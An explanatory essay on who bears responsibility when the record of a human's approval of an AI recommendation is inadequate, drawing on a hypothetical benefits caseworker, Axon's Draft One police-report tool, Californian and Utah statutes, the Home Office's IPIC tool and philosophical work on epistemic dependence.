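# Who is responsible when the record of a human's judgement in an AI-assisted decision is inadequate

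## What a record of human judgement contains, and three questions of responsibility

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision about a person, then require a member of staff to approve the recommendation before it takes effect. The decision may concern a job application, an insurance claim or a welfare benefit. The approval is recorded in a log, and that entry is enough as long as nobody complains. But if the decision turns out to be wrong, someone may ask what the staff member saw, how long they had and whether they could have refused. Nobody can answer these questions from an entry that contains only a name, a time and the word "approved", so the parties end up disputing the missing evidence as well as the decision.

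Almost every such dispute involves the same three parties. The authoriser is the person whose approval gives the decision effect. The deploying organisation uses the AI system and employs or engages the authoriser. The provider is the company that develops and supplies the AI system or the system that records approvals.

### What it means to authorise a decision

Approving differs from supervising in what happens if the human does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the two roles to a gate and a switch. The human is a gate if no decision can be made without their contribution, and a switch if the process reaches a decision by default and the human can only stop or change it. An older scale of automation levels places a computer that acts if the human approves just one step below a computer that gives the human a short time to veto, but Baum and Laux argue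 that the two differ in kind. A mandatory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, makes the same distinction for institutions, between a power to override, which lets people correct errors, and a required approval, which prevents the action until someone signs.

So an authoriser is always among the causes of the decision. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility, and a person can be a necessary cause of a decision without having judged anything. Baum and Laux add that two people in identical causal positions may think differently. One may form a view independently of the machine, like a radiologist who reads the scan and the patient's history as well as the software's flags, while the other sees the case only through what the machine presents.

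Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that authorisation is "more than obtaining a signature". The authoriser needs access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. British data protection law contains a similar test. A significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated, and the person affected then gains extra safeguards. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the ability to influence that outcome and the authority to alter it, understand the system through suitable training, and take account of the data behind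 the decision. This has to happen in every case, before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls a review that the affected person requests afterwards human "intervention" rather than "involvement". Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, gave 29 May 2026 as the end of the consultation on the guidance and expected a statutory code of practice later in the year.

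The same click can pass or fail this test. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on recruitment tools, describes a hiring manager trained to review every score. The manager reviews the candidates the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a human clicked on each one.

### The caseworker's log: conditions and reasons

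In an invented case, a caseworker at a benefits agency receives an AI system's recommendation to suspend a man's benefit. She approves it, and the agency stops his payments. The log contains her name, the time and the word "approved". Some weeks later the suspension proves wrong, because the system had matched the man with somebody else's earnings. Decisions on benefits have legal effect, according to both the ICO and *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, so how the agency made this decision matters legally.

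Her entry is a bare log of who gave the approval and when, with nothing about how. An agency could end up with such a log by following respectable advice. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a 2026 standard from the software security organisation OWASP that calls for little more than the agency has: audit logs of security-critical actions with the approver's identity, a timestamp, the parameters of the action and the outcome.

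The record lacks both the conditions of the caseworker's judgement and her reasons. The conditions are what she was looking at and in what order, how much time she had, her workload and training, and what power she had to refuse. The reasons are her own grounds for approving. Either can exist without the other, although people tend to call both "the context" of a decision.

Suppose she had typed "undeclared earnings" as her reason, and the summary on her screen had omitted a warning in the system's full output that the match rested on a name alone. Her reason would be sensible given what she saw, and only a record of the screen could show where things went wrong. Hill calls this kind of loss qualification attrition. In his example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and a supplier remains available. By the time it reaches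 the executive, the finding has become that option A is optimal, which can happen without anyone along the way being incompetent.

Conversely, a perfect replay of her screen, showing that she had four minutes and a working "refuse" button, would not show whether the evidence convinced her or she wanted to clear the queue. It also matters when she writes her reasons down. Seck argues that institutions need a record of the reasoning as it occurred, and that a summary written afterwards cannot replace it. A caseworker who writes down her reasons after a complaint arrives already knows which ones would help defend her decision.

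By contrast, *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) contains a much fuller sample record, for the diagnosis of an equipment fault. The reviewer rejects one argument for a sensor fault because a source excludes this serial number, adds the argument that replacing the sensor had not fixed the problem, and then authorises a different diagnosis, giving a reason each time. The record points to a stored snapshot of the evidence. It also includes the scores before and after the review. The sensor diagnosis falls from 0.91 to −1.02 while its rival stays at 0.84, so a later reader can see that the human changed the result. Even so, the sample covers only some of the conditions of the review, with no field for how long the reviewer took or how many other cases were waiting.

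More of either does not make the decision correct. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a framework in which an AI-produced item that needs human adjudication can be released only with the recorded acceptance of an authorised person. The paper states explicitly that this guarantees human authority but not human correctness. In this framework, a record that the person formed a view before seeing the AI's answer is optional.

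### Blame, answerability, liability, discipline

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes four senses of responsibility: a basic moral capacity, a virtue ("a responsible child"), a duty that comes with a role, and what is at stake when people hold someone responsible for what happened. The last sense has several forms, and the caseworker could face any of them.

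Moral blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves reproach for it; it may depend, as Hill notes, on what the person knew and controlled. Answerability is the position of someone whom others can properly ask to explain and justify a decision. Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, separates it from liability and treats it as a relation: one answers to those who have the standing to call one to account. The caseworker may owe an answer to the claimant, her manager and a tribunal, and none to a curious neighbour. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, or exposure to a legal penalty. Professional discipline is what an employer or a professional body does about a breach of the standards of the job, from a warning to the loss of a licence. (Usage varies. The public administration scholar Dubnick, whose scheme appears in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), applies "blameworthiness"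 to people who must give account because of their status, such as military commanders.)

Answerability comes before blame and need not lead to it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes two kinds of answer that can prevent blame. A justification denies that there was any fault. The caseworker might say that the evidence in front of her supported suspension and that anyone competent would have approved it. An excuse admits the fault but gives a reason not to blame her. She might say that she should have caught the mismatch but could not reasonably have known that the screen omitted the warning. Both answers depend on facts about what she saw and could do. With only a bare log, she has to ask others to take her word for those facts, so the missing record can hurt her as much as the man who lost his benefit.

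Ordinary people also distinguish between some of these notions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research on harm caused by machines, in which respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more. The study treats this as a difference between moral blame and financial responsibility.

### Three questions about one wrong suspension

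The three questions of responsibility are who is responsible for the decision, who is responsible for the inadequate record, and who bears the loss when nobody can establish the facts any longer. People arguing about human approval of AI decisions often slip from one question to another, because in simple cases a single party is the answer to all three, though this is not true of the benefits case.

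The caseworker is the obvious person to answer for the decision, because it had to pass through her and nobody else can give her reasons. The agency may have to answer for it too, since the claimant will see the suspension as the agency's act. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that, for many of the systems the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the affected person has a right to an explanation from the organisation that deploys the system, as the agency does here. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right places no duty on the provider, which knows most about the system's internals.

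Responsibility for the record is a separate question. The agency chose a log with three fields, or accepted the one the provider shipped, and the caseworker could not have added a fourth. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* takes from Duff the principle that responsibility after the event depends on responsibility before it, so people answer for failures in what it was their job to see to. The ICO's draft guidance instructs the organisation, here the agency, to keep a record of how the human was involved. The agency would fall short of that instruction even if the caseworker had reviewed the file for an hour and the suspension had been right. But if the screen had offered a box for reasons and she had left it blank against instructions, she would be partly responsible for the gap.

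Suppose the claimant seeks compensation for the weeks without money and alleges that nobody really looked at his case. The caseworker approved hundreds of recommendations that month and remembers none of them, and the log cannot establish whether anyone looked. A court must still decide, using the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a fact. If the claimant has the burden, he goes uncompensated, although he neither made the decision nor kept the record. The agency must pay if the burden is on it, even though its caseworker may have been careful.

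In one ordinary case, then, the caseworker is responsible for the decision, the agency is responsible for the record, and the claimant bears the loss. Treating these three questions as one leads to mistaken conclusions. The caseworker's name on the entry does not make her responsible for explaining why it is so thin. The agency may also pay compensation only because it cannot prove she was careful, so the payment does not show that she was careless.

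### When a record can answer a question of fact

A log can be complete, authentic and safe from tampering and still be useless for settling the point in dispute. The technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, July 2026) gives a criterion for telling when this is the case.

Begin with a finding of fact that someone has to make for legal purposes. Janssen calls it a determination, D. Call the record E. The record answers D if there is some procedure f that takes E as its input and returns the true answer, f(E), in every case within the scope of the question. In other words, the truth about D has to be a function of what E contains. A function yields one output for each input. If two cases leave identical records, and the true answer is yes in one and no in the other, then no procedure can be right about both, and the record does not answer the question. (Janssen's word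 for this property of a record is "answerability", which is unrelated to the answerability of persons.)

The criterion covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events and how they relate to each other. Janssen leaves out fairness, non-discrimination, transparency and other evaluative or statistical properties. The criterion therefore covers whether the caseworker had authority to refuse at 14:32, but not how good her review was. The British test of meaningful involvement seems to fall only partly within the criterion, since her authority is a matter of fact but the weight she gave the data is partly a matter of evaluation.

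Questions in scope have the form "Did an event of type X, belonging to legal category C, stand in relation R to an event of type Y?" A record can be used to answer such a question only if it contains, explicitly or in some equivalent form, both a typing, which maps the recorded event to the legal category, and the relation R, such as derivation, authority or validity in time. Without the typing, a log may show that data left the building but not that the law protects data of that kind. If the relation is missing, the log may show that an employee used a delegated power but not that the power was still valid at the time.

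On Janssen's analysis, whether a human was able to intervene depends on whether someone had the authority to do so, and a usable window for exercising it, at the point of decision. A caseworker might approve a recommendation at 14:32 in either of two situations. In the first, the recommendation reaches her at 14:20 with the claimant's file, and she can refuse it with one click. In the second, it arrives seconds before 14:32 in a batch of forty, and the system blocks refusals by staff of her grade. She was able to intervene only in the first case. Both cases leave the same log entry, so an investigator who relies on that entry alone will reach the same verdict on both and be wrong about one of them.

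To fix the typing, the entry would have to show whether she exercised a power to decide or merely acknowledged that the item had appeared on her screen, since "approved" can mean either. To fix the relation, the record would have to link the approval to the authority she held at that minute and to the period between the recommendation appearing and the suspension taking effect. The bare log identifies her without showing what she was allowed to do, and its single timestamp does not show how long that period lasted. A few extra fields would be enough for this question, but they would still contain nothing about her reasons.

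The result applies only to the record, and an investigator may have other evidence. The agency might keep tables of staff permissions, or a colleague might remember that refusals did not work. Adding these to E may make the answer recoverable. In Janssen's account, the log alone can only raise a suspicion.

Janssen claims only that typing and relation are necessary. A record with both may still be incomplete, selective or false, and the human it describes may have been incompetent or too slow. The EU AI Act requires human oversight, and Janssen's legal claim is only that a bare log cannot serve as evidence that effective oversight was possible. Such a log may still satisfy part of the Act's separate duty to record events. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* finds that the Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification.

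The inference from identical records to the absence of any reliable procedure seems valid, but it assumes a log without authority or timing, so the premises already contain much of the conclusion. How well experts would do with real records remains an open question. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of practitioners would judge the same cases, one from an action log, one from a log with the relations added, and one from a record with relations and legal typing. They could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July 2026 version reports no results, and recruitment had not begun. Janssen also concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the records organisations keep already contain both features.

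## How recording systems leave out the human's judgement

The benefits caseworker's log had no field for how long she had or whether she could refuse. Other records are inadequate for different reasons. An organisation may require staff to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, discard material that existed at the time of the decision, or keep a record that looks complete but misdescribes what the reviewer did. The cause matters for responsibility because nobody can fill in a field that does not exist, whereas a person who deletes a draft or signs a false statement could have avoided doing so.

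### Four causes of a thin record

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, ran into the problem of the missing field with Helios, a system that lets border officers search watchlists. After Helios launched on 2 October 2024, officers who thought an entry was wrong could not correct it themselves and had no proper channel for reporting it. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, staff sent 87 correction requests in ten days to a team that could no longer act on them. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form a year later, and by March 2026 it had logged more than 6,500 incidents and removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Helios does not record approvals of AI recommendations, but the cause is the same as in the benefits case, because officers initially had no proper place to record their judgement that an entry was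 wrong. According to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*, Border Force developed Helios with the defence company BAE Systems, but the ICO addressed its reprimand to the Home Office.

When a system asks for reasons for one choice but not the other, the gap is harder to explain as an oversight, because the designer must have thought about reasons and decided when to ask for them. Responsibility for discarded material, such as the working notes that Canada's immigration department deleted from its Chinook tool, depends a good deal on who discarded it, when and why.

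A false description can be the fault of the person who signed it, or of an employer who drafted a statement that no busy reviewer could honestly sign. If an AI wrote the reasons, the signer may not have chosen the words.

### How a Draft One report is made and lost

Axon Enterprise, the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to American police, makes Draft One, software that writes first drafts of police reports. The officer who signs the report is the authoriser in a slightly stretched sense, because the officer approves an account of events rather than a decision about someone. But a court may rely on that account when deciding whether to hold a suspect in jail.

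Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes how an officer produces a draft. The camera uploads its audio when the officer stops recording, and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between roughly 200 and 800 words. The officer can also type or dictate further details, which Axon compares to an informal memo that only the officer will see. Draft One combines all this into a single narrative, with bracketed placeholders where the audio lacks information.

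The officer then fills in the placeholders and edits the text. Before using the full draft, they type their name under a statement which, by default, says that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believe it accurately represents their recollection.

What Draft One saves depends on the department's records system. If the department uses Axon's, Draft One saves the narrative to the cloud when the officer inserts it into the report. If it uses another company's, the officer copies the draft from a browser tab and pastes it into the report, and closing the tab destroys the draft. Axon says this is intentional, to keep reports from being stored outside the department's own records system. The details that the officer typed or dictated before the draft was generated are also lost, although the audit trail notes that the officer supplied some.

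The signature can also be missing. Under the May guide, an officer can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software prompts for a signature.

### EFF's investigation and Axon's reply

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an American digital rights group that opposes police use of such tools. In July 2025 it published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and its records requests to dozens of police agencies. It found that a department could export two kinds of log. The log for a report shows whether the officer requested a draft and signed the statement. The log for an officer shows the same two events, any changes to the Draft One settings, and ordinary activity such as logins and uploads. Neither log shows what the AI wrote or what the officer changed.

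Departments also struggled to identify which reports involved the software. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because its reports carry a disclosure that staff could search for. An Axon representative first told police in Frederick, Colorado, that no filter existed. Axon then exported the list for them, which it could do because it tracked the use of Draft One internally. At least in that case, the provider had a better record of the software's use than the department whose officers signed the reports.

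The body-camera recording makes up for some of this, because anyone who has it can check whether a suspect said the words in the report. But suppose a report contains the phrase "made a threatening gesture", which is EFF's example. Draft One works from the spoken words and not from the video, so either the officer added the gesture from memory or the AI inferred it from the talk. A defence lawyer would want to know which, since only the officer could have seen a gesture. The finished report and the log could be identical in both cases. Running the software again would not settle the question, because nobody can tell whether it would produce the same draft twice.

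In December 2025 EFF argued that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could falsely blame the AI for the contradictory passage, and that Draft One makes this claim hard to disprove. An honest officer who rewrote most of a bad draft also has no way to show that she did.

At a roundtable discussion of Draft One, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said that the company does not store the original draft, "by design", because it does not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a word processor involves one author, while Draft One involves two parties. EFF has the stronger argument, because the AI's draft is what the officer was supposed to review and is therefore part of the conditions under which the officer made a judgement,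 whereas an officer's own abandoned draft is only an earlier stage of the same person's thinking.

EFF goes further and describes the product as designed to defy transparency. The manager's remark supports part of that claim, since nobody can disclose an earlier draft that wasn't kept. He also mentioned a more ordinary reason, not wanting extra copies floating around, but in either case Axon chose to discard the drafts.

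Departments chose to buy the software, and they control several of its safeguards. An administrator can reword the officer's statement, require a minimum amount of editing, or have Draft One insert absurd errors that the officer must remove before using the text. Axon's example of such an error, in the March 2026 edition, is an international spy network made up of highly trained squirrels. Prosecutors can refuse police narratives written with AI, as the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, does. An ordinary officer can edit the draft and sign the statement, but did not decide whether the software would keep the original.

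### What California and Utah require

California changed the rules on 1 January 2026, when Senate Bill 524 took effect. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and the governor signed it on 10 October 2025. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, officers who rely too much on AI may review its drafts less critically.

*California Penal Code section 13663* requires each law enforcement agency to have a policy that every report written with AI must name the program and include a fixed disclosure sentence. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and must maintain an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage behind the report. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. Vendors may not share, sell or otherwise use the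 agency's information except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order, although they may access it to fix faults, reduce bias or improve the system.

The duty to keep records therefore falls on the police and not on Axon. An early version of the California bill would have required every draft to be kept and the program itself to maintain the audit trail. The police union group PORAC objected, and its president said in a statement carried by the public radio station KVPR (2025) that keeping every version would have burdened short-staffed forces and created broad liability. The enacted version requires departments to keep less material but makes them responsible for the audit trail, so a department whose software discards the first draft must either stop using the software or get its vendor to change it.

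Keeping the first draft would let a court compare it with the signed report, but the court could still mistake the AI's work for the officer's, or the reverse. Draft One can shorten or lengthen a draft on request, so the AI may have made some of the changes between the first draft and the final report. The first draft may also contain details that the officer typed in beforehand. The California statute does not clearly require anyone to keep those notes, and Axon does not store them.

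The statute also provides that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, while the signed report can. An officer who signs the report therefore vouches for the AI-written sentences left in it, but is not bound by those the officer struck out.

Utah acted earlier and required less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as SB 180 and in force since 7 May 2025, requires a department to have a policy on generative AI, which must warn employees that violations may lead to discipline. A report written with the help of generative AI must contain a disclaimer and the author's certification that they read and reviewed the report for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep a draft, and it places no duty on vendors.

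Utah's certification is hard to verify because an officer who spent twenty minutes comparing the draft with the recording would sign the same words as one who skimmed the draft. As introduced, a follow-up bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required each department to publish which safeguards it switches on, leaves off or lets employees bypass. This would have documented some of the conditions under which officers sign, but only for the department as a whole, not for individual reports.

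### Police, prosecutors and a court commissioner in 2026

After California's bill became law, the police in Fresno said their system already produced disclosures and audit trails, and needed only a small change to put the disclosure on every page. Axon promised to comply with state and federal law, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. By March 2026 its user guide listed an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so Axon appears to offer some way to keep originals. The May edition lists the same report but still says that drafts in Axon Evidence, the version for departments that use another company's records system, exist only in the browser tab.

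The 2026 guides also list usage reports, which count the drafts each user generates and the reports each user submits or copies. Axon promotes these to administrators as a way to drive adoption. They partly address EFF's complaint that departments could not tell who was using the software, but a count of drafts does not show who wrote which sentence.

Phoenix began a 90-day trial of Draft One on 1 October 2026. Each officer must sign an attestation and find an error planted in the draft. Ann O'Brien, the city councilwoman who pushed for the trial, told ABC15 in *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* that officers therefore cannot just tick a box. The planted error forces an officer to look for something, but if it is absurd, finding it shows only that the officer read that sentence, not that the officer compared the rest of the draft with what happened. Phoenix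 plans to track measures including overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend writing, none of which concerns the accuracy of the reports.

A court in the same county has already found such an attestation inadequate. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that in November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, considered a domestic disturbance case from the town of Gilbert in which the officer had used Draft One and signed the default statement. Fenzel rejected the felony charge for a reason unrelated to AI, which was that there was too little evidence of a threat of imminent injury. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed.

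Fenzel had gone further in a drink-driving case the same month. A state trooper had used another product, Truleo. According to the report, all its facts came from the trooper's account, but the original account was not in the papers. Fenzel could not tell which allegations the AI had written, found no probable cause and released the suspect. California's law might not have helped him, because it requires departments to keep the AI's first draft but not the account an officer gave the AI. Gilbert's police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised these concerns.

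The county's prosecutors had meanwhile sent police agencies a sample disclosure, but admitted that they did not know what judges wanted. An officer who signs it declares that AI served solely as a writing aid for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts and retains full responsibility. This would be true if the officer had typed the report and asked an AI to tidy it, but false for a Draft One report, because Draft One's AI composes the first narrative from a recording. If a department adopted this wording for all its AI tools, every report would have a disclosure, but some disclosures would misdescribe how the report was written.

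### IPIC: reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

In the second case, the recording system belongs to the organisation that uses it. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) selects migrants for possible enforcement action and recommends a next step, such as preparing to remove someone from the country. It uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the caseworkers who accept its recommendations are still authorisers.

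Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes redacted training manuals for the tool, which the campaign group spent a year obtaining. A caseworker can accept the tool's recommendation, reject it or put the case on hold, and must give a reason unless they accept. Reasons for rejection are chosen from a menu, followed by an optional text box. The Home Office redacted every menu option in the manuals except "reason not listed". The version of the tool for people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit, has no means of recording why a caseworker accepted a recommendation.

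According to the manuals, reasons for rejection help staff find problems in the rules or the data. This makes sense to someone who maintains the tool, because a rejection may reveal a fault and an acceptance looks like success. But for the person facing removal, the dangerous mistake is a careless acceptance, and the tool does not require staff to explain acceptances.

In several versions of the tool, a caseworker also has less time to change an acceptance (five days) than a rejection (twenty days). The EU Settlement Scheme version has no such difference, since both outcomes take effect when new recommendations arrive the following week. In October 2024, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argued that the menu and the time limits both push officials towards accepting recommendations.

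That is plausible, but the group gives no acceptance rates, and choosing an item from a menu takes seconds. The shorter time limit for reversing an acceptance may simply be meant to avoid slowing enforcement, since an accepted case waits in the tool before anyone acts on it, while a rejected case can wait without delaying anything. Whatever the purpose, on the tenth day a caseworker can still change a rejection to an acceptance but can no longer reverse an acceptance in the tool.

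IPIC stores little more than a log afterwards. A search for a person returns the recommended action, its status and the date the status changed. The Home Office's data protection assessment suggests that IPIC keeps each recommendation for at least five years and deletes the other personal data. Someone examining an old accepted recommendation in IPIC might therefore be unable to see what the vulnerability tab contained on the day of acceptance. The Home Office's main casework systems hold information about the same person, but that information may have changed since.

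The manuals also give little idea of what a proper review would have involved. In the version covering migrants who must report regularly to the Home Office, Privacy International found no guidance on how to review a recommendation. The manual for digital reporting tells staff to accept only appropriate recommendations and to check that the personal details are correct.

### The complaint and the Home Office's position

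Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS tags. It alleges several breaches of data protection law. One allegation is that human review may be so inadequate that some decisions count as solely automated. It asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools.

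Part of the evidence came from Duncan Lewis, a law firm that represents migrants and had searched the files its clients obtained from the Home Office. Jeremy Bloom, a consultant solicitor at the firm, said in a statement published by Privacy International that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations "without any reasons given". He gave no figures, and the firm's clients are not a random sample. But his account fits the tool's design, which does not require caseworkers to give reasons when they accept a recommendation.

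The Home Office maintains that its staff decide. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records its position in an earlier dispute over access to the manuals. The Home Office said that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that an acceptance does not trigger action by itself, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. The digital reporting manual confirms this for the version of the tool it covers. The extra step gives staff another opportunity to think and perhaps another place to write down a reason. A reason may therefore exist elsewhere when an acceptance in IPIC has none, but the extra step is not evidence that anyone wrote one.

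In that decision, the ICO accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. However, it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, and Privacy International points out that the ICO did not comment on the nature and scope of the human review.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating the 2025 complaint. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still listed no outcome in May 2026. The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September, and in November its spokesperson said only that it was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration matters. The Home Office has not changed its general position. When the Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, criticised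 its use of AI in October 2026, it replied that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

The Home Office says it developed IPIC internally. Privacy International also found a contract under which a company called BJSS worked on expanding the tool in 2021 and 2022. The Home Office could still have the tool changed, whereas a small police department might have to use Draft One as supplied. IPIC already had a menu for explaining rejections, and the Home Office could have added one for acceptances. IPIC users called managers assign cases and choose filters, so they influence what and how much a caseworker sees. The caseworker makes the choice to accept, but in the EU Settlement Scheme version would have to use another system to explain it.

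## The case for holding the person who authorised responsible

A Home Office caseworker who accepts an IPIC recommendation may have nowhere in the tool to explain why, but has still chosen to accept it. The case for holding the authoriser responsible starts from that choice. Its defenders can admit that the software was poor and that the log was worse. They hold that a person should have to explain any decision that takes away someone's benefit or liberty, and that whoever approved the decision took on that duty by approving it.

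### What an approval promises

Someone who approves a decision assures other people that she has judged the case. When the benefits caseworker approves the suspension, the agency relies on that assurance and stops the claimant's payments without reopening the file. If she clicked without reading, she has misled both the agency and the claimant, even if the suspension is correct. She is responsible for that false assurance whatever the software did, and it is a separate wrong from any error in the decision.

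In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call for a named person on every consequential decision, both in AI laboratories and in the hospitals, banks and ministries that use their systems, so that a committee cannot obscure who made it. They observe that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges already sign for what they do. Naming a person would also make it harder for someone to avoid blame for a morally dubious decision by attributing it to an automated process. Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022) discuss this evasion in *Designing for Responsibility*, and the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call it agency laundering.

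What people commit to when they approve something depends on the wording. A Californian police officer who signs an AI-assisted report verifies that its facts are true. Someone who clicks a button marked "approve" commits to less, and a new caseworker could sincerely think it means only that she has seen the item. The case for holding the authoriser responsible is strongest where the organisation has explained what approval means and the authoriser had a real choice about giving it.

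The authoriser is also the only person who can give her own reasons. The agency can explain how the system matches earnings records, but it can only guess why she found this match convincing. Perhaps her only reason was that the system recommended it. Even that is worth asking about, if the philosopher Emma Rooksby is right about people who work with expert computer systems. In *How to be a responsible slave* (2009), Rooksby borrows L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing a claim, which means feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which means deciding to act on it. An air traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear. She may believe what she sees and still accept the computer's information, because it is usually more reliable than she is. For the authoriser, deferring could be sensible or reckless, depending on what she knew about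 the system and how long she had, and her own account is the natural place to start.

Defenders also argue that holding the authoriser responsible deters carelessness, because a person who expects to have to explain an approval has a reason to read the file first. But this assumes that reviewers will get credit for being careful, and they may not. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes social workers who risk blame whether they follow a predictive tool or override it. If they override it and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for enforcing the bias. Reviewers who fear blame in this way will make whichever choice draws fewer complaints.

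Rosenbacke and colleagues see this danger, and give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing, rather than by its outcome. That seems right, but it requires a record of more than the person's name. If the log contains only the name, a caseworker who read the file for ten minutes has no better proof of her care than one who read it for two seconds, so the threat of blame gives her less reason to read carefully.

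### Van den Hoven on being in a position to judge

The caseworker might reply that she had forty cases an hour and nobody could have judged them properly. A defender of personal responsibility can answer that, in that case, she should not have approved them. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set out the theory behind this answer in a 1998 essay.

Van den Hoven began with the worker's excuse. In Rooksby's summary, a worker is "epistemically dependent" on a system if she has good reason to trust its claims but cannot check them herself. She works in an "epistemic niche" if she cannot inspect what the system is doing, has to decide quickly without outside help, and may be relying on errors she cannot detect. Van den Hoven calls a worker in both situations epistemically enslaved and argues that she can neither decide for herself what is right nor fully justify to others what she did.

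Van den Hoven limits this excuse by considering what the worker did earlier. Anyone who has a task also has what van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, calls a "meta-task responsibility", a higher-order duty to ensure that one can carry out one's ordinary duties adequately. Under the 1998 definition, if A's task is to bring about X, A must ensure that conditions allow A to bring about X, and to do so without causing harm. So a worker who knows that she will depend on a system she cannot check should first ask whether it is acceptable, with effort proportionate to the damage an error could do. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it leaves the road, but may be to blame for setting off exhausted.

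The benefits caseworker is a hard case for this theory because she cannot change the software. Rooksby distinguishes meta-task duties that concern a person's own capacities, such as learning how the system works, from those that concern outside conditions, such as whether the system is sound and whether colleagues are doing their part. In her example, a man who lives alone has to feed his dog. He must keep his Saturdays free and know which bus goes to the butcher, and he must also allow for the shop running out of meat, since nobody else will. Rooksby argues that in an organisation, duties about outside conditions belong to the whole group until it gives them to someone.

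Rooksby gives two practical reasons for not assigning these duties to every employee. A caseworker is not a software specialist and will not find a programming error that the designers missed. The information on her screen may also come partly from her superiors, so a duty to ensure its accuracy would require a junior employee to catch her managers distorting the facts, which Rooksby calls asking the impossible.

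In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to score applications for risk, according to Sattlegger and colleagues. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand and could label them fraudulent. They saw the score but not the factors behind it, which for years included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials told their managers that the procedure was doing harm, and one manager noted their "resistance". The department's legal advice was that it was merely carrying out existing law, and nobody resolved the concerns. The authority labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and 94% of these judgements were wrong. It applied that label automatically to anyone who had to repay more than €3,000, so officials could not have prevented all of the errors by reading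 the files more carefully.

Van den Hoven wrote the Dutch study with two others. It places the duty mainly on the developers and senior managers, who should have made it possible for officials to use the model responsibly. The study concludes that it would be unfair to hold the officials morally responsible for harm when their working conditions prevented them from doing their task properly.

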